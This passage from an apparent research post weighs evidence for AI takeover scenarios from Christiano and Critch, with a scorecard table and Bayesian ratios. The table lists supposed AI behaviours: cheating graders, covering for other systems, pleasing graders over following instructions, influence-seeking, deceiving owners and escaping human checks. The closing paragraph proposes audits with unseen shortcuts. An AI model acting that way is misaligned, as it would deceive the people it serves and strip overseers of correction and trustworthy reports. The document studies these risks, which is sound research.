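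The modest rise in software releases also suggests that firms holding back from AI might not be losing much business, at least for now. The range is 0.9 to 1.2.

### The scorecard

The table lists the seven claims with enough evidence to score, then eleven that are not yet due. The eleven don't count toward the result, and their third column gives the condition that hasn't been met instead of the rival's expectation.

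| Claim | Source | Rival's expectation or missing condition | Sceptical | Sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People notice and fix early proxy failures | Christiano 2019, Part I | The same, with fixes that keep working | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Measured output outruns the real goal | Christiano 2019, Part I | A temporary gap caused by human bottlenecks | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| AI persuades better than it helps people find the truth | Christiano 2019, Part I | AI improves both | 0.8 | 1.3 |
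| Systems knowingly cheat graders and cover for one another | Christiano 2021 | Accidental loopholes that engineers close | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Systems learn to please the grader rather than follow instructions | Christiano, against Ngo | Systems learn to follow instructions | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Influence-seeking arises by default | Christiano 2019, Part II | Bad habits without lasting hidden goals | 0.8 | 1.2 |
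| Competition drives automation whoever leads | Critch 2021 | Firms adopt AI because it is useful | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Institutions mostly manipulate the people they serve | Christiano 2019, Part I | AI does much of the institutions' work | Not due | Not due |
| Fixing proxies becomes too hard for human reasoning | Christiano 2019, Part I | The world is too complex for people to follow | Not due | Not due |
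| Large-scale correction meets resistance | Christiano 2019, Part I | Millions of capable AI systems pursue simple goals | Not due | Not due |
| Humans permanently lose influence over society | Christiano 2019, Part I | Power-seeking AI runs much of the economy | Not due | Not due |
| Automated companies or police forces seize resources | Christiano 2019, Part II | Influence-seeking systems hold such posts | Not due | Not due |
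| Many systems fail together and people can't recover | Christiano 2019, Part II | Society can't manage without the systems | Not due | Not due |
| AI advisers and factories deceive their owners about money | Christiano 2021 | AI controls investments and company reports | Not due | Not due |
| People lose every independent check on AI | Christiano 2021 | AI runs the sensors, audits and law enforcement | Not due | Not due |
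| Automated firms no longer need human workers | Critch 2021 | AI can do nearly all work, including physical work | Not due | Not due |
| Regulators lose track of automated firms | Critch 2021 | Those firms trade faster than people can follow | Not due | Not due |
| Governments can't stop automated firms | Critch 2021 | Those firms supply most of what people need | Not due | Not due |

The first five claims test the same idea, that training produces systems which pursue results that look good instead of what people want. The later ranges are adjusted for evidence already used in the earlier ones, so a scorer can multiply them. The product is 0.45 (−1.1 bits) for the sceptical scorer and 5.6 (+2.5 bits) for the sympathetic one. Someone who initially gave the idea a 20% chance would end at about 10% using the sceptical scores and 58% using the sympathetic ones.

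Part II and Critch's stories have separate scores because their proposed causes differ. Part II's score ranges from −0.3 to +0.3 bits and the score for Critch's claim from −0.2 to +0.3, so neither is far from zero.

All the claims about people losing the ability to correct the systems are among the eleven not yet due, so the sympathetic total of 58% is not the probability that humans will lose control.

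The two scorers disagree mostly about cheating. If the sceptic used the sympathetic scorer's ratio for that claim and changed nothing else, the sceptic's total would rise from 0.45 to about 1.1, which slightly favours Christiano. If the sympathetic scorer used the sceptic's ratio, the sympathetic total would fall from 5.6 to about 2.2.

New audits could narrow this disagreement fairly soon. Researchers could give each new model the same access to hidden solutions and include some shortcuts that its developers haven't seen. If cheating stayed near zero, the sympathetic scorer should lower the ratio. If models stopped using the familiar shortcuts but still used the new ones, the sceptic should raise it.
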